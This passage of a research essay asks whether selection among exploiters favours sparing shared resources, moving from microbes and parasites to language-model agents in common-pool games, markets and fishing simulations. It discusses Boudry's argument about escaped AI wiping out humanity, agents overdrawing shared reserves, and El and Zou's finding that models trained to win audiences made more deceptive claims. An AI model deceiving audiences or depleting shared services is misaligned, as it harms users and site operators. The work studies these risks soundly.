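|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1.00 | – |
| 10% | 86% | 0.86 | 1.73 |
| 20% | 63% | 0.63 | 1.25 |
| 30% | 20% | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| More than a third | Nothing | 0 | 0 |

When 30 percent of players are heavy users, a heavy user gets less than half of what everyone had at the start. It still gets twice as much as its restrained neighbours, so players keep switching to heavy use. A player who switched back would be worse off immediately. If the players needed the stock to survive, selection would have driven them extinct through changes that each benefited the player who made it.

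Evolutionary suicide can happen without destroying the resource. In a model of several parasites that infect the same hosts, *Revisiting implementation of multiple natural enemies in pest management* (2022) finds that one or more of the parasites can evolve to extinction. The amount of harm that most benefits one parasite depends on how much harm the other does, and for some combinations there is no stable level at which both can settle.

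### Do exploiters seldom destroy what they live on?

Boudry argues that parasites seldom drive their hosts extinct and predators seldom eat all their prey. He uses this to question whether AI systems that escaped human control could wipe out humanity.

There are good reasons to think he is right about whole species. As hosts become rare, a parasite has more trouble spreading between them and may die out before the hosts do. Prey may also survive in places that predators cannot reach. On the simulated grid described earlier, greedy predators ate all the prey in their patches and died there, while predators and prey survived elsewhere.

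But the evidence from nature is biased, because the most destructive exploiters do not last long enough for biologists to study them. Suppose ten new parasites appear every year. Five destroy their hosts, and themselves, after ten years, while the other five survive for ten thousand. At any time, there will be about 50 of the first kind and 50,000 of the second. A biologist who surveyed them would find that only about one in a thousand was destructive, even though half of all the parasites that ever appeared were destructive.

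This means that counting the survivors cannot settle the question, though it does not prove that destructive exploiters are common, since the figures are invented. A better method is to follow new pairings from the beginning, as ecologists did with the crayfish introduced to Swedish lakes, where many populations grew and then collapsed. Some *Myxococcus* cheaters destroyed their populations in the laboratory, though researchers choose strains and conditions in which such effects are easy to see.

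New pairings of parasite and host are also the better comparison for AI, because websites and the agents that use them have had only a few years together. Most parasites alive today have a long history with their hosts, which have had time to evolve defences.

In a footnote, Boudry mentions an exception: humans drove several species of large animals to extinction at the end of the last ice age. He thinks this has little bearing on AI because the hunters were much more intelligent than their prey, whereas escaped AI systems would have to compete with obedient ones. That may be a good answer to fears of an AI takeover. But the hunters also did not depend on any one kind of prey, and that advantage matters more for shared resources. When mammoths became scarce, people could live on other food and still kill a mammoth when they found one.

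A parasite with a single host cannot destroy it and move on to another, but an AI crawler that ruins one website still has millions of others. Boudry's rule is therefore most reliable for exploiters that depend on one resource they cannot replace.

The rule also covers only extinction. A parasite that killed nine in ten hosts would satisfy it, as would crawlers that caused most small websites to close but left the large ones running.

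Cooperation among exploiters may make matters worse for their victims. Harrison, Browning and colleagues (2006) infected insects with *Pseudomonas* and found that bacteria producing siderophores killed them faster than cheaters did. The producers share the iron that siderophores collect, so they grow better and do more damage. Cressler and colleagues explain that when harm depends on a public good like this, closely related parasites should be more harmful. The opposite would be expected if harm came from each parasite taking what it could for itself. Likewise, crawlers that shared tricks for getting past a website's defences would cooperate with one another but put more load on the site. Cooperation among AI agents therefore doesn't show that they will spare what they use.

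### From microbes to AI agents

Some conditions in these experiments have close parallels in AI. Agents can exploit what others produce, users copy some configurations more than others, and a company that runs all its agents from one configuration has a group without cheaters. The droplet experiments also have a parallel wherever the resources an agent saves benefit its own lineage. A firm with its own computing budget should come to favour efficient agents, just as droplets favour efficient cells.

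Like the yeast producers, an agent that contributes to a public good can keep a private share of the benefit. If it repairs a free program, it gets the repair first and can fit it to its own task, so some agents should keep contributing even if most do not. But an agent that makes fewer requests to a crowded server keeps nothing for itself, because whoever asks next gets the spare capacity. The yeast results are therefore a reason to expect some agents to go on producing public goods, but not to expect restraint in using common pools.

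A bigger difference is that microbes need the resource to reproduce, so cheaters that use up the glucose or iron stop multiplying too. AI agents multiply when people copy them, and people may keep copying an agent after a website it overused has closed, because the agent still works elsewhere. That would weaken or remove the check that stops cheaters in yeast. The check should be stronger for agents that depend on a single service, since users would notice when that service failed.

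People can also change AI agents directly. A developer who sees trouble coming can rewrite a prompt the same day, whereas a yeast cell that has lost the invertase gene cannot resume making the enzyme when its culture is dying. Recovery could therefore be much faster than in microbes, provided somebody notices the problem and has a reason to act, but developers can make agents greedier just as quickly.

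How fast conditions change may matter as much for AI as it did for yeast. The mixed cultures survived a gradual increase in dilution because producers had time to become more common. If demand grows as fast as it has at GitHub, a service could be in trouble before users find out which agents are harming it.

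## What happens when language-model agents are put under selection

Since 2024, researchers have let populations of language-model agents compete and copied the more successful ones to see what spreads. Selfish agents took over in some experiments and mostly died out in others. Much of the difference comes from how the researchers set up the competition: how many agents shared a resource, whether they could respond to one another, and which rivals they had to outdo.

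### Users who copy better-paid users

The experiment by Willis and colleagues comes closest to the problem of agents that share an online service. The earlier examples from their common-pool game used players who always hold back or always take double, but in the experiment the players followed strategies that language models had written.

Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini each wrote 512 collective and 512 selfish strategies for each of three games. The instructions used four synonyms for each attitude, such as "altruistic" and "prosocial" or "selfish" and "opportunistic", so that the results would not depend on a single word. A typical selfish strategy by Claude for the public goods game contributes nothing in the first two rounds, sometimes contributes after that if enough others do, and contributes nothing in the last round.

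The simulated population had 512 users, each with one model and one attitude. In every generation they played in random groups until each had taken part in four games of twenty rounds. Each user then looked at one randomly chosen peer and switched to that peer's model and attitude with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−*β*(*π′* − *π*)))

Here *π* is the user's own total reward and *π′* is the peer's, both scaled from 0 to 1, and *β* is the strength of selection. At the standard setting of *β* = 1, a user copies an equally successful peer half the time and copies a peer whose reward is 0.1 higher 52.5 percent of the time. Such small differences can add up over 2,000 generations. In each generation, a user's model and attitude also each have a 0.25 percent chance of changing at random.

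A user who switches copies the peer's model and attitude, but gets a random strategy by that model with that attitude rather than the peer's exact one. The table gives averages over the last 100 generations of 100 runs. Welfare is 0 percent if a group collects the lowest total possible in the game and 100 percent if it collects the highest.

| Game | Users per group | Users with a collective attitude | Welfare |
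|---|---|---|---|
| Common pool | 4 | 56% | 91% |
| Common pool | 64 | 19% | 15% |
| Public goods | 4 | 40% | 65% |
| Public goods | 64 | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 4 | 18% | 57% |
| Collective risk | 64 | 9% | 23% |

In the common-pool game, a welfare of 91 percent means each user collects about 39 units, close to the 40 each would get if everyone held back throughout. In groups of 64, each user collects fewer than 10, although the full stock per person is the same. In the public goods game, each user would end up with 40 units if everybody contributed and 20 if nobody did. Users end up with about 33 each in groups of four and 21 in groups of 64.

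In the collective-risk game, each user either keeps one unit per round or contributes it to prevent a disaster. If at least half of the group contributes, everybody receives 2 units, so the best outcome is for exactly half to contribute. Large groups scored 23 percent, compared with 4 percent in the public goods game. But a group of 64 in which nobody ever contributed would score 24 percent, so the few users who did contribute were mostly wasting their units.

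### Why sixty-four users do worse than four

Willis and colleagues do not calculate the two-thirds threshold mentioned earlier, but it follows from their equations. Suppose that a share *c* of the *n* users always takes *S*/2*n* from a stock of *S* and the others always take double. Together they leave

*S′* = *cS*/2

After regrowth by the rule given earlier, with *k* as the capacity, the next round starts with a stock of

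(3*c*/2)*S* − *c*²*S*²/(2*k*)

When the stock is small, the second term hardly matters, and the stock changes by a factor of about 3*c*/2 per round. It can recover only if this factor is greater than 1, which means that *c* must be greater than two thirds. With fewer restrained users, the stock shrinks in every round, whatever its size. With more, it settles at a level where growth exactly replaces what the users take:

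*S* = *k*(3*c* − 2)/*c*²

This formula also shows what happens if a single user takes double for ever.

| Long-run result | 4 users | 64 users |
|---|---|---|
| Each user's take per round if all hold back | 0.125*k* | 0.0078*k* |
| Stock with one heavy user | 44% of capacity | 98% of capacity |
| The heavy user's take per round | 0.111*k* | 0.0154*k* |
| Each restrained user's take per round | 0.056*k* | 0.0077*k* |

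In a group of four, the heavy user eventually damages the stock so much that it earns less than it would have by holding back. In a group of 64, its income nearly doubles permanently, while each of the others loses less than 2 percent.

The next user in the large group then faces almost the same choice. By the same formula, each of the first 20 users gains in the long run by switching to heavy use, given what the others are doing at the time. After the twentieth switch, the stock is down to 13 percent of its capacity, and a heavy user earns about a quarter of what each user earned at the start.

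Even in a group of four, an agent can gain from heavy use if the game is short. The stock starts full and takes time to fall, so until the thirteenth round a lone heavy user collects more per round than it would if all four showed restraint. Over the twenty rounds that Willis and colleagues used, it collects 46 units instead of 40, as calculated earlier. Its total would fall below the total under restraint only after about fifty rounds.

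These calculations assume that nobody changes behaviour during a game, but the models' strategies do change, mostly in response to the size of the remaining stock. Claude's selfish strategies, for example, start aggressively but hold back more in later rounds, probably because the stock is running low. The formula explains why large groups are more vulnerable, but it can't predict the exact figures in the experiment.

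### Selfish instructions that spared the stock

Without selection, random changes would keep the collective share at about half, so 56 percent is only slightly more than expected by chance. The 91 percent therefore doesn't show that selection strongly favoured the collective attitude. Selection had a much clearer effect on the choice of model. In groups of four, 84 percent of users ended up with Gemini, and these users were almost evenly divided between the collective and selfish attitudes.

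Gemini's strategies kept the common pool productive in groups of four even when every player had selfish instructions. When Willis and colleagues made selection four times as strong, the share of users with collective strategies fell to 12 percent, but welfare rose to 94 percent because 87 percent of users now had selfish Gemini strategies. In the public goods game, by contrast, stronger selection reduced welfare in groups of four from 65 to 49 percent.

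So an instruction to be selfish is a poor guide to how an agent will treat a resource, and an instruction to be collective can be just as misleading. When the prompt used the word "collective", all three models wrote common-pool strategies that were closer to their selfish ones than to those they wrote for the other three synonyms. In groups of 64, Gemini's collective strategies achieved only half the possible welfare, even with no selfish players present.

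Willis and colleagues suggest that group selection helped the collective attitude in small groups, since some of these will consist entirely of collective users. If half the population is collective, one random group in 16 will be entirely collective when groups have four members, but almost none will be when groups have 64. But users form new groups at random for each game, and restraint that lowers a user's own payoff cannot spread under those conditions, for the reason given in the discussion of Maynard Smith's haystacks. One of the researchers' own tests also counts against their explanation. When each user played 16 games per generation instead of four, the luck of landing in a good group mattered less, yet the results barely changed.

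A better explanation is that a player in a small group can change what the others do. In the public goods game, Gemini's collective strategies are closest to the rule "contribute if all three others did so in the last round". If three partners start by contributing and then follow this rule, a player who always contributes ends up with 40 units, and one who never contributes ends up with 21.5.

Suppose a group of 64 has one free rider, and the other players contribute as long as at least half of the group does. The free rider then collects almost 3 units per round instead of 2, and the others keep contributing. The players see only how many others contributed, so they could not single out the free rider.

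If the selfish Gemini strategies spared the common pool for a similar reason, their low use was thrift rather than restraint. The published results don't settle this. To find out, one would have to replace a single Gemini player with a heavier user of the pool and see whether the replacement earned more.

### Beating the neighbours or beating the population

A small group does not protect cooperation if its members compete only with one another. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in a different collective-risk game. Six players start with 40 units each and put 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool ends below 120 units, an equal share of which is 20 per player, a catastrophe destroys everyone's savings with a probability that the researchers vary.

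Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite nearly always contributed exactly its share. Qwen3-235B usually contributed 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the last, which often made the group miss its target. Groups of six Gemini copies always reached the target, but groups of five Gemini copies and one Qwen reached it in only 11 of 30 games.

Suppose the risk is 90 percent and a lone Qwen skips the last payment. The pool stops at 118 units, leaving Qwen with 22 units and each of its partners with 20, so their expected payoffs are 2.2 and 2 units. If Qwen had paid, all six would have kept 20. Skipping therefore lowers Qwen's expected payoff by almost 18 units, but puts it 0.2 units ahead of each partner.

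Huynh and colleagues used the average payoffs from such games to calculate which model would spread if agents copied those who earned more. When the whole population was a single group of six, selection favoured Qwen. At 90 percent risk, this selection led groups to reach the target in 47 percent of games, compared with 76 percent if a model had been picked at random. In a population of 30 that kept forming random groups of six, selection favoured Gemini when the risk was 50 or 90 percent. The switch from Qwen to Gemini occurred at a population of only seven or eight.

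The reason is the same as in the experiment with iron-gathering bacteria, where producers gained only if productive tubes supplied more of the next generation. If Qwen competes only with the five agents it has just harmed, a tiny lead over them is enough. In a larger population, it also has to compete with agents from groups that met the target and kept their 20 units.

Small groups encourage restraint because whoever does the damage also suffers from it, but a small population discourages restraint because harming one's neighbours is then a way of getting ahead. In the study by Willis and colleagues, users avoided this second problem because they compared themselves with peers drawn from the whole population. A firm that ran four agents on one database and kept whichever did best would still have this problem.

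Gemini's advantage in larger populations disappeared under weak selection, and the winner could change when the researchers removed one of the candidate models. But a related experiment gives some support to the larger-population result. According to Huynh and colleagues, Luis Celiktemel and others found in 2026 that agents' prompts evolved towards defection under selection between individuals but remained cooperative under selection between groups.

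Four of the five models also contributed when there was no risk of a catastrophe and their money protected nobody, so these results don't show that the models had worked out when cooperation is beneficial. They seem to have come to the game with a habit of paying a fair share, and selection then determined which habits spread.

### When a partner can answer back

Cooperation does better when agents meet in pairs. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) used the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Each match lasted 1,000 rounds.

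Four models wrote aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies in response to three styles of prompt. A simulated population began with four agents of each attitude and kept copying the more successful ones until only one attitude remained. Cooperative agents won most often in ten of the twelve combinations of model and prompt, and neutral agents narrowly led in the other two. Aggressive agents took over in 2 to 27 percent of runs, compared with the third expected by chance.

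Aggressive strategies failed because their victims stopped cooperating, so a few early gains of 5 points were followed by hundreds of rounds at 1 point. With GPT-5.4 Mini and the plainest prompt, they averaged about 1.1 points per round, compared with 2.3 for cooperative strategies.

This protection has limits too. Zúñiga Bolívar also tried populations that started with eight aggressive agents out of twelve and gave each move a 10 percent chance of being reversed. Aggressive agents then won 52 to 77 percent of the time, about as often as their share of the population would predict. Errors make it harder to tell an exploiter from a cooperator whose move was reversed, and when few agents start out as cooperators, they seldom meet one another.

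Zúñiga Bolívar notes that these results seem to conflict with those of Willis and colleagues but does not settle why. The most likely reason is that a player in a pair can stop cooperating with a partner who exploits it. In an anonymous group, a player can respond to someone who takes too much only by taking more itself, which also hurts everyone who was holding back.

The same difference may explain a puzzling result with GPT-4o, an older model. *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies* had 50 GPT-4o agents play the repeated prisoner's dilemma on various networks while their prompts evolved for 100 generations. Cooperation persisted on every kind of network tested, though it was much more stable on some than on others.

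But GPT-4o did badly in an early experiment where agents never met the same partner twice. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) had twelve agents play a donor game. In each round, one member of a pair could give some of its resources to the other, who received twice the amount given. Donors saw how generous the recipient had been in the previous round and some of the history of the recipient's earlier partner. After twelve rounds, the richer half survived, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own.

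Over ten generations, donations by GPT-4o agents declined. Gemini 1.5 Flash changed little on average, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet became much more generous in three of its five runs. The first generation gave away an average of at least 50 percent of its resources in those three runs, and 44 and 47 percent in the other two, where cooperation did not develop. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that cooperation develops only if initial generosity is above some threshold. If so, generous agents are like the timid mice in the haystacks, which spread only if they were common to begin with.

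All three models are now out of date, but the experiment raised a problem that later experiments had to deal with. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose strategies they had read, and new GPT-4o agents were often less so. Donations could therefore change over the generations even if generous and selfish agents survived equally often. Separating this effect from the effect of selection requires a population that copies its members in the same way but without favouring the successful.

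### A market that never explains itself

In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) included such a population. They also hid the rules from their agents, so that any change had to come from copying and removal rather than planning.

The markets had 20 agents, which all used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts. In each of 25 rounds, every agent had to multiply two pairs of five-digit numbers and subtract one product from the other. The agents had no memory, got no feedback and did not know that they could go bankrupt.

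Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units. In the other, wrong answers carried no penalty, but an agent paid one unit for every token (a short piece of text) it produced. When an agent ran out of money, a new one replaced it, with a prompt adapted from one of the five most profitable agents. Claude rewrote these prompts under instructions to vary them, but with no information about which changes would be profitable.

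In the accuracy market, an agent had to get 80 percent of its answers right to break even, but the first agents got 37 percent right. In the token market, the first agents used 309 tokens per answer, which lost them 209 units each time. At these rates, a typical agent in either market would go bankrupt within five rounds.

The neutral condition had no money. In each round, the researchers replaced two randomly chosen agents with variants of other randomly chosen agents. They ran each condition ten times.

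| | Correct answers, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy market | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
| Token market | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
| Neutral condition | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

The changes in the neutral condition were not statistically significant, but they suggest that Claude may tend to make prompts more thorough when it rewrites them. This tendency could also explain some of the improvement in the accuracy market. The agents in that market still ended up significantly more accurate than the neutral ones, though the difference in tokens was too small to be sure of. The evidence that selection changed the agents is strongest in the token market, where they changed in the opposite direction from the neutral ones.

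The family trees are also evidence of selection. In eight of the ten runs of the token market, all the final agents descended from a single founder, which never happened in the neutral condition. The surviving prompts in the token market contained phrases such as "You are a silent calculator", while those in the accuracy market included the instruction "Double-check your calculations".

### Traits that come along for the ride

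Accuracy collapsed in the token market because Claude gets more multiplications right when it writes out the steps, which takes tokens. The market did not reward agents for being wrong. Biologists call traits correlated if they change together under selection because they have a common basis. Selection for one then changes the other, even if the other brings no advantage of its own.

Accuracy and token use correlated at 0.82 across the 1,751 agents in the experiment. The correlation was about as strong in the neutral condition as in the two markets, so it comes from how the model works rather than from the incentives.

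The same thing could happen with the use of shared services. If people choose agents for speed, and the faster agents also happen to retry failed requests without waiting, overuse would spread even though no customer asked for it. But if agents that write less also make fewer requests, charging for tokens would reduce the load on these services. Predicting which will happen requires measuring how these traits correlate in a given model.

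Pilgrim and colleagues did not test overuse, because their agents had no common resource to exhaust. Each agent paid for its own tokens, so using fewer cut its own costs but left no more for the others. The agents competed only for the 20 places in the market. The experiment is therefore evidence about how quickly selection can change agents, not about whether it favours restraint.

The market was also unrealistic because its customers kept paying for arithmetic that was wrong nine times out of ten, which real customers would soon notice. Pilgrim and colleagues accept that bad agents are less likely to succeed where people check the work, but point out that people often cannot or do not check.

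El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over simulated customers, voters and social media readers. A model wrote competing messages about the same product, candidate or news story, and 20 simulated people chose between them. The researchers then trained the model on the winning message. This is training rather than selection among agents, but success with an audience still determines what the next version is like.

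After one kind of training, Qwen's social media posts beat those of its untrained version 57.5 percent of the time, and the share of posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7 to 4.8 percent. Llama's sales pitches won about 56 percent of the time, and the share of pitches misrepresenting the product rose from 2.3 to 2.6 percent. Both models had been told to stay truthful. Real people also preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches, in 520 of 925 choices.

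Harmful content became more common in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of harm. The exception was Llama on social media, where disinformation fell from 7.8 to 5.5 percent even though the posts became more popular. El and Zou describe models as becoming more successful at the expense of honesty, but their abstract pairs some of the gains with harms from a different model or training method. Within individual models, the link between success and harm is less consistent. With one method, the share of Qwen's sales pitches that were misleading rose from 0.9 to 1.4 percent, while its sales hardly improved.

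Some of these false claims may have been a side effect of selection for a more enthusiastic style. Others probably won customers directly, as when a model made up the detail that a watch case was soft silicone. The audience could not check either kind of claim. The simulated customers also started afresh with every product and could not become suspicious, so the experiment did not capture how false advertising might use up the public's trust, which could be regarded as a common pool.

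### Why selfish hunters did badly

The most encouraging result comes from *Why Are We Moral?* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2025), which simulates a society of hunter-gatherers. Each run starts with eight language-model agents, two of each of four moral types. Universal agents care about everybody, reciprocal agents about those who care about others in return, kin-focused agents about their families, and selfish agents only about themselves. The agents gather plants, hunt, share food, fight, rob one another and have offspring of their own type.

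Selfish agents survived to the end in four of 20 runs, kin-focused agents in eight, reciprocal agents in ten and universal agents in twelve. But when food was scarce, or agents had less opportunity to talk before acting, selfish agents survived in two of eight runs and kin-focused agents in none.

Selfish agents failed mainly because they needed other agents' help. Hunting in a group was safer and more successful than hunting alone, and in most runs the agents could see one another's moral type and avoid bad partners. When food was scarce, selfish agents also attacked each other as rivals. They did worst when moral types were hidden, surviving in none of four runs, because their aggression soon revealed that they were selfish.

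The researchers also seriously handicapped the selfish agents by defining them as agents that reproduced but did not look after their young, who started life weak and usually needed food from a parent. A selfish agent that fed its own children might have done much better. The exact ranking is also uncertain because there were only four or eight runs per setting.

More importantly, hunting together is different from sparing the prey. Cooperation helped these agents take more from their surroundings, and plants and animals came back after a set delay. Members of a group can cooperate well with each other and still harm what they live on, as did the bacteria that killed insects faster by sharing iron.

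*The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) simulated agents that fished from a shared stock and learned from one another. In harsh conditions, populations of larger models lasted longer if they began with altruistic attitudes. Smaller models overfished and collapsed early whether they began altruistic or selfish. When the smaller models had more time to adapt, those that began selfish often survived longer, because altruistic ones sometimes caught so little that they starved.

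So restraint can go too far. But comparing an altruistic population with a selfish one shows only which would be better off on its own, a point Wynne-Edwards and Williams never disputed. Finding out what selection favours requires putting both types in the same population, as Willis and colleagues did.

### What was inherited, who selected and what was shared

| Experiment | What agents inherited | What decided which agents spread | What agents shared |
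|---|---|---|---|
| Willis and colleagues | A model and an attitude | Users copying better-paid peers | A stock, a public good or protection from a loss |
| Huynh and colleagues | A model | Payoffs compared within one group or a larger population | Protection from a loss |
| Zúñiga Bolívar | An attitude | Points against all types of opponent | Nothing beyond each pair |
| Vallinder and Hughes | Advice from survivors | Wealth after twelve rounds | Information about past generosity |
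| Pilgrim and colleagues | A rewritten system prompt | Profit and bankruptcy | Places in the market |
| El and Zou | A model's trained values | Choices by a simulated audience | The audience's attention |
| Zhou and colleagues | A fixed moral type | Survival and reproduction | Food and joint hunts |

The last column explains much of the apparent contradiction. Cooperation did best where agents could refuse to deal with a bad partner, as in the prisoner's dilemma and the hunts, and worst in large anonymous groups, where each selfish user did only a little harm to each of the others. A public website with thousands of unknown visitors is much more like the large groups, so results from pairs of agents are weak evidence that restraint will survive there.

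Inheritance affects how much selection can change agents' behaviour. In the experiment by Willis and colleagues, users could choose among only six combinations of model and attitude, and selection could not produce a strategy better at exploiting others than those the models had written at the start. Pilgrim and colleagues allowed every new prompt to differ from its parent, and within 25 rounds the agents behaved in ways the original prompt had not called for.

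The good result in small common-pool groups might not hold under this kind of variation. A prompt could make an agent hold back for sixteen rounds and take double in the last four. With three restrained partners, that agent would collect about 45 units instead of 40, and the stock would look healthy for most of the game. If users could rewrite prompts freely, someone would probably find such a prompt, and others would copy it.

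Selection in these experiments also relied on limited information. The simulated users saw what their peers had earned, the market used each agent's balance, and the audiences saw two messages. None of this information showed how an agent's success harmed the others. The experiments also didn't include a developer who notices the damage and changes what gets copied, which is how Boudry and Friederich expect people to keep AI domesticated.

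## Can rules, prices and foresight make restraint pay?

Unlike microbes, AI agents can in principle foresee a collapse and agree on a limit. The people who run shared services can also charge for use or shut out heavy users. In experiments, foresight has helped agents preserve a shared resource, but an agent that expects others to use it up has little reason to hold back. Rules and prices can change that if somebody enforces them.

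### Five agents and a lake

Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, tested foresight with GovSim, a simulation in which five copies of one language model share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Every month, each agent privately decides how much to catch. The agents then see what everyone caught and discuss it, and the remaining fish double, up to the 100-ton limit. The fish die out if fewer than 5 tons are left. Starting from a full lake, each agent can therefore catch 10 tons a month indefinitely. Two other versions use the same arithmetic, but the agents are shepherds who share a pasture or factory owners who pollute a river.

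GPT-4o kept the resource going for twelve months in 53 percent of its runs, Claude 3 Opus in 47 percent, GPT-4-turbo in 40 percent, Qwen-110B in 20 percent and GPT-4 in 7 percent. The smaller models never did, and most of them used up the resource in the first month.

Piatti and colleagues blame poor foresight. When they tested models alone, none chose a sustainable catch more than 30 percent of the time, and the models that chose sustainable catches more often also preserved the resource for longer in the group. Warning agents that stocks would fall if everyone took more than a stated amount prolonged survival by four months on average. The warning was meant to make agents ask "What if everybody does that?", but it also gave them the exact limit, so they may have needed help with arithmetic more than with moral reasoning.

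These models are long out of date. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) repeated the fishing version with several of them and added others. GPT-4o, GPT-4-turbo and the newer DeepSeek-V3 survived in every run. GPT-4o-mini emptied the lake in the first month, but lasted the full year with the warning. Another version used the same arithmetic, but the agents shared a house and had to remove rubbish instead of catching fish. Five models that had failed at fishing kept the house habitable for twelve months, so an inability to plan cannot fully explain their failure at the lake.

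Newer models still struggle when a resource is scarce. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) changed the fishing game so that each agent needed 7 units of fish per round to stay in it. The study tested eight newer models, though none was among the strongest of 2026. When fish were plentiful, at least one agent lasted all twelve rounds in 72.5 percent of runs. When the lake shrank until it could no longer feed all five agents, this fell to 20 percent.

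In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) had four copies of GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite or Grok 4.3 draw electricity from a reserve that refills itself. Each agent had instructions to keep its own supply going. All three models preserved the reserve when their combined demand was no higher than its fastest rate of refilling, but overdrew it when demand was 10 or 20 percent higher. The agents could have reduced their demand, but at the 20 percent level they requested an average of 21 percent more than the maximum refill over the first twelve rounds.

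Selfishness alone does not explain this. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that purely selfish users would preserve the reserve if they valued each round's supply at 95 percent of the previous round's, so that supply ten rounds away would count about 60 percent as much as supply now. The agents behaved more like users who cared less about the future. In line with this, *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) describes an experiment by Nguyen and others in which agents that explicitly considered future consequences preserved a common pool better than short-sighted ones.

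But the agents that shared the reserve could not communicate or see what the others took. An agent that expected the others to drain the reserve might behave just like an impatient one.

### When foresight is not enough

A ton of fish left in a half-empty lake becomes two tons by the next month. If five agents then take both tons in equal shares, the agent that spared the ton gets back 0.4 tons. So an agent that expects the others to take everything next month does better to take the ton now, however far ahead it can see.

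Foresight can even make matters worse. Suppose everyone knows that fishing ends after month twelve. If four agents take 10 tons each in a given month, the fifth can also take 10, or grab the remaining 60 and end the game. From month eight on, grabbing pays more, since holding back would bring at most 50 tons. If all five realise this, they will all grab in month eight and get 20 tons each. In month seven, waiting is therefore worth 30 tons, 10 that month and 20 the next, so an agent would rather grab 60 immediately. The same reasoning applies to each earlier month, back to the first.

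If nobody knows when fishing will end, the fishers can't reason back from a last month. Suppose the chance of another month is always the same and the other four fishers keep to 10 tons each. A fisher who holds back can then expect to catch more in total than one who grabs, if that chance is greater than five in six. An agent whose owner plans to use it on a website only once has no such reason to spare the site.

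Short-sighted agents can also ruin a resource for farsighted ones. Curvo and colleagues mixed GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3 agents in groups of five. Groups with one GPT-4o-mini agent survived in every run, those with two survived in one run of three, and those with three never got past the first month. GPT-4o-mini usually took less once the others had explained the problem, but by then the lake was no longer full. In one conversation, a DeepSeek agent suggested a limit of 10 tons each, which is sustainable only when the lake is full. If one agent takes 20 tons in the first month and every other catch is 10 tons, the lake falls to 80 tons, then 60, then 20, then nothing.

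To save the lake, somebody has to take less than the usual share for a while. The farsighted agents sometimes did this, but the recovery is a public good, so they gave up part of their catch for a benefit that everyone shared equally. The experiment did not copy successful agents. If users had copied whichever agent caught the most in the first month, they would have chosen GPT-4o-mini, and a second copy of it was enough to make most groups fail. If they had compared whole groups over a year, they would have chosen DeepSeek-V3, because five copies of it caught about 119 tons each, while five copies of GPT-4o-mini caught only 20.

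Talking to a greedy agent sometimes helps. Piatti and colleagues added a newcomer with selfish instructions to groups of four GPT-4o agents that had already fished together for three months. In one run, the others persuaded it to catch less. But survival fell from 53 to 33 percent overall, and the average catch fell by almost half.

### Farmers and cheaters

*Emergence of Agriculture in an Artificial Society of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Hamon, Sánchez-Fibla and colleagues, 2026) combines foresight with copying. Its agents are simpler programs than language models, and each learns by trial and error to increase its own reward. They can gather a wild plant or cultivate a more rewarding crop by watering it and removing weeds. Cultivation takes effort, the reward comes later, and any agent can harvest the crop.

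The discount factor determines how much an agent values later rewards. Farming emerged with a discount factor of 0.999, which gives a reward one simulated year (40 time steps) away 96 percent of its full value. A factor of 0.9 would give it only 1.5 percent. When wild food was scarce, groups of four patient agents took up farming, but impatient agents did not. When wild food was plentiful, patient agents did not take up farming either. Crawlers with other websites to visit are in a similar position to agents with plentiful wild food.

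With more than about five agents, foresight was no longer enough for farming to develop, because cheaters harvested what others had tended. The limit rose to about ten when agents kept their positions between training episodes instead of starting in random places.

Hamon and colleagues then let agents with high rewards reproduce and removed those with low rewards. Each new agent inherited everything its parent had learned. Farming now persisted as the population grew to 32, the maximum allowed. They call this process social learning and describe it as a "firewall" against cheaters. But copying the successful and removing the unsuccessful is selection in Lewontin's sense, and a cheater with a high reward could reproduce as easily as a farmer. The result is therefore evidence that selection can favour looking after a shared resource.

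The reason is less clear. The early farmers' copies may have shared the land mostly with one another, like bacteria in a well with a single founder. Releasing trained cheaters among established farmers would be a harder test.

### Policing inside the group

Instead of relying on copying to keep cheaters rare, a group can stop them from profiting. The evolutionary biologist Steven Frank modelled this in *Mutual policing and repression of competition in the evolution of cooperative groups* (1995). Each individual has a level of competitiveness, *z*, and puts some effort, *a*, into policing the others. Leaving out any direct cost of competing, its success is

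*w* = (1 − *ca*) × [*ā* + (1 − *ā*)*z*/*z̄*] × [1 − (1 − *ā*)*z̄*]

*ā* and *z̄* are the group's averages, and *c* measures how much policing takes from the individual. The first factor is what the individual has left after its policing. The second factor is its share of the group's resources. Policing ensures that the group divides a fraction *ā* equally, and members compete for the rest. The third factor is the group's total output, which competition reduces. *Repression of Competition and the Evolution of Cooperation* (Frank, 2003) gives the example of overgrazing, which increases one member's share but leaves less for the group.

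If policing is complete, *ā* is 1 and everyone gets the same share, however competitive they are. An individual can then do better only if the whole group does better. This is usually true of chromosomes, because both members of a pair have the same chance of ending up in an egg or sperm cell.

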